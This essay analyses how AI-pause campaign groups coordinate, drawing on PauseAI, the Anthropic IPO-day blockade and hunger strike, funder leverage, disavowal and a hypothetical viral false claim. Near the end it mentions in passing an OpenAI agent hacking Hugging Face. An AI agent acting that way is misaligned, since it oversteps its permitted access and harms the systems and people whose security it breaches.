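A shared event needs much less agreement than a shared organisation. PauseAI planned its London march in February 2026 with groups concerned about present harms. Morgan attributes what appears to be the same march to Pull the Plug, a new group whose launch Roger Hallam had announced. Hallam co-founded Extinction Rebellion and was one of the five Just Stop Oil members jailed in July 2024. PauseAI would presumably not accept him as a member while he favoured breaking the law, but people with very different records can march together if everyone behaves lawfully that day. PauseAI says that at an assembly after the march, people who had come because of present harms came to support a pause.

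Settling on a common demand is harder, even among people who agree about the danger. In November 2026, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz argued over whether to press for a worldwide pause or for individual companies to stop on their own. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to people who mainly want companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop too. He also thinks the two positions differ less in practice than they appear to.

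He may be right about what either man would support, but campaigners still have to choose a specific demand. PauseAI asks only for a treaty that binds everyone, because it doesn't want opponents to be able to say that the West would pause while China won. A protester who tells Anthropic to stop tomorrow invites that argument. Stop the AI Race demands that each company head promise to pause if the others do. This is a reasonable compromise, because a company can make that promise on its own without having to pause on its own.

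Regular contact between groups takes little effort and can prevent mistakes, even when nobody is obliged to follow the advice they get. One PauseAI volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. At a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had worked on climate change pointed out within minutes that companies could set up a sham body to certify themselves, and gave examples from greenwashing. The volunteer might have taken months to discover this alone.

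Voluntary training works similarly. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a conference where volunteers made signs, learned to lobby, met politicians and protested. Local organisers presented tactics that had worked for them, such as recruiting at festivals and following up repeatedly with representatives, which others planned to copy. In Australia, one volunteer spent about six hours on his first email to a politician. His chapter now shares sample emails and the replies they got, and an experienced volunteer can come along to a first meeting.

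Training can make speakers more alike even when it is optional. A shared fact sheet is less likely to do this than a shared script, because a nurse and a programmer can draw different arguments from the same correct figure. But someone needs to keep the fact sheet up to date, because a wrong number on a popular one would appear in dozens of independent speeches, and every speaker would think they had checked it.

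### The blockade and the hunger strike at Anthropic

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people rallied outside its San Francisco headquarters. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that their worries ranged from an AI bubble to companies doing their own research with models they can't control. Around noon, dozens sat or stood in the doorway, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). They refused to leave when security guards asked, and police began making arrests at about 2:30 p.m. Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, reports that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, and planned to release them with a court date.

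Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Trazzi had given the same danger as his reason for marching in March. But the protesters disagreed on who should act. Those in the doorway were trying to stop Anthropic directly, while Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said the next step was for governments to forbid recursive self-improvement.

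Coxon and David Krueger, both better-known critics of the companies, spoke at the rally. Krueger is a professor who founded Evitable, one of Irreplaceable's partners. Speaking there was enough to put them in the same news reports as the arrests, whether or not they endorsed the blockade. A separate name protects a moderate group only if its people also stay away from events where others break the law. For Coxon, staying away would have meant giving up the chance to address a crowd and several reporters.

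Four days later, a 22-year-old named Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. His demands included that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement, stop training and developing AI, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). He set eight conditions, and TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he promised to end the strike if any one was met. One condition was apparently a public warning that "AI might kill everyone".

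A list like this lets the company choose whichever condition is easiest to meet. As Pho notes, Anthropic had already warned in its stock market filing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a blunter warning might be easy for it to give. A group with an agreed demand would probably have persuaded Callender to drop some of the eight conditions, but one person on hunger strike doesn't need anyone's approval.

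Several people fasted with Callender on Thanksgiving. On 2 December, the tenth day of the hunger strike, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures.

Some of that reluctance goes back to Reichstadter's strike a year earlier. In the comments on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought the strike would impress only people who already agreed and might encourage others to harm themselves for attention. The reader reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it. Another was undecided about hunger strikes but thought the community was far too quick to call them useless. The first reader's fear of imitation was reasonable, since Trazzi had already followed Reichstadter's example, but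 Callender's strike doesn't show which reader was right about persuasion.

### Who can enforce a rule?

PauseAI can expel a member or revoke a chapter's licence. Between separate groups, the main options are money, jobs, moderation and public criticism.

Funders seem to have the most power to enforce shared rules, but they would mostly discipline groups that already behave well. They could require every group they support to stay nonviolent and correct errors within a day, and cut off any that refused. But the riskiest tactics are cheap. Callender's strike needed very little money, and Stop AI relied mostly on volunteers. A group with other sources of money can also defy a funder. Transformer points out that ControlAI's published strategy includes more than 500 words criticising Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety.

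Pressure from funders also helps the movement's opponents. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an October 2026 article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, presented the movement's donors, nonprofits and political committees as a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown. Groups that share a goal and some funders will always look a little like this from outside. If funders privately told groups which frame to use, that would suggest the article was right, whereas a published condition such as "no violence, and correct your mistakes" is easy to defend.

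Employers can't silence people by firing them. After the Center for AI Safety dropped John Sherman, he launched his own organisation later that year to talk to the public about extinction. He lost an employer's backing, and the center no longer had to answer for him. Moderators can't silence people either, since someone banned from one server moves to another, where perhaps nobody will warn them.

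Criticism from allies may influence activists more than the movement's critics expect. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly told activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. He had no power to make them stop, but they would have found it hard to dismiss him as a lobbyist for OpenAI. Groups seem much less willing to criticise allies over tone than over violence. One of Elmore's critics says he repeatedly asked PauseAI and PauseAI US to oppose what he considered unfair personal attacks by her, and that both refused.

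### Does disavowal protect moderates?

PauseAI's policy is to dissociate itself publicly and quickly from anyone who advocates violence. Simpson and colleagues expect such dissociation to increase any benefit that moderates get from a radical flank, but they didn't test this. There seems to be no good experiment comparing moderates who condemn a radical group with moderates who say nothing.

A group that disavows an attack can get a brief defence into news coverage that still links it to the crime. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI and Stop AI both said that the suspect had never been a member. Goldman reported this fairly, but the article's headline still grouped them together as "the anti-AI groups facing questions". Staying silent would probably have been worse, because reporters had already found the suspect's messages on PauseAI's server.

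Publicly condemning radicals is less useful when hardly anyone has heard of them. A press release about a three-person group could give it more publicity than it would ever get by itself. A private message to the few officials who might be confused would work just as well.

Psychologists have studied how to stop people from blaming a whole group for what a few members do. In experiments published in 2020, Emile Bruneau, Nour Kteily and Ana Urbiola got people in Spain to notice that they blamed Muslims in general for terrorism by individual Muslims, but didn't blame their own group for violence by its members. Participants then blamed Muslims less, and the effect was still there a year later. An AI group might therefore gain more by asking whether all conservationists are to blame when one commits arson than by condemning violence again. This may not work as well for AI campaigners, because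 it relies on people noticing a double standard, and many people have no opinion about AI campaigners.

### A false claim a week before a vote

Suppose 11 state senators will vote next Thursday on a bill requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the result depends on one undecided senator. This Thursday, a volunteer for a local group misreads a report about a test in a simulated hospital and posts a video claiming that a company's AI killed two hospital patients and that the company hid the deaths. By Friday the video has three million views.

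| Arrangement | What it lets the groups do that week | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation controls all messages | Delete the video and issue one correction | The whole campaign is responsible for the error |
| A shared ask | Keep asking the senator for the same bill | Nobody has a duty to correct the video |
| A shared rule on accuracy | Hold the volunteer to a promise he has already made | Strangers who reposted it made no promise |
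| Regular contact | Check the claim once and warn every group within hours | Some groups may not answer the phone |
| Separate names | Tell the senator truthfully that he speaks for another group | She may know that the groups share a funder |
| Fact sheets and training | Offer a true incident in place of the false one | Speakers may prefer the more dramatic story |

Full control gives the best chance of catching the mistake before anyone sees it, if volunteers submit their videos for approval. But if a mistake is published anyway, a company's lobbyist can tell the senator that the campaign behind the bill spread a lie, and the campaign will be responsible for the video.

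Independent groups would do best with a combination. On Friday morning, someone who understands the technical report checks it and messages the other groups, which stop sharing the video. The volunteer's group gets him to replace it with a correction. A policy group phones the senator's aide before the lobbyist does, explains the error, and describes a real incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. The correction may reach only 50,000 of the three million viewers, but informing the senator's office matters more because the senator has a vote.

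A 2020 study favours correcting the video openly, especially when so many people have already seen it. The groups might worry that a public correction would spread the story further. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this with 1,718 people, some of whom first met a false claim in the correction itself. A week later, those people were, overall, no more likely to hold the misconception than people who had heard neither the claim nor the correction. The participants had no stake in the claims, however.

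A volunteer who made an honest mistake will usually agree to this, especially if the request comes from someone he knows. If he refuses, his group can expel him and tell the senator that it has, but it can't take the video down. He may conclude that the group is too timid and start his own group before the vote.
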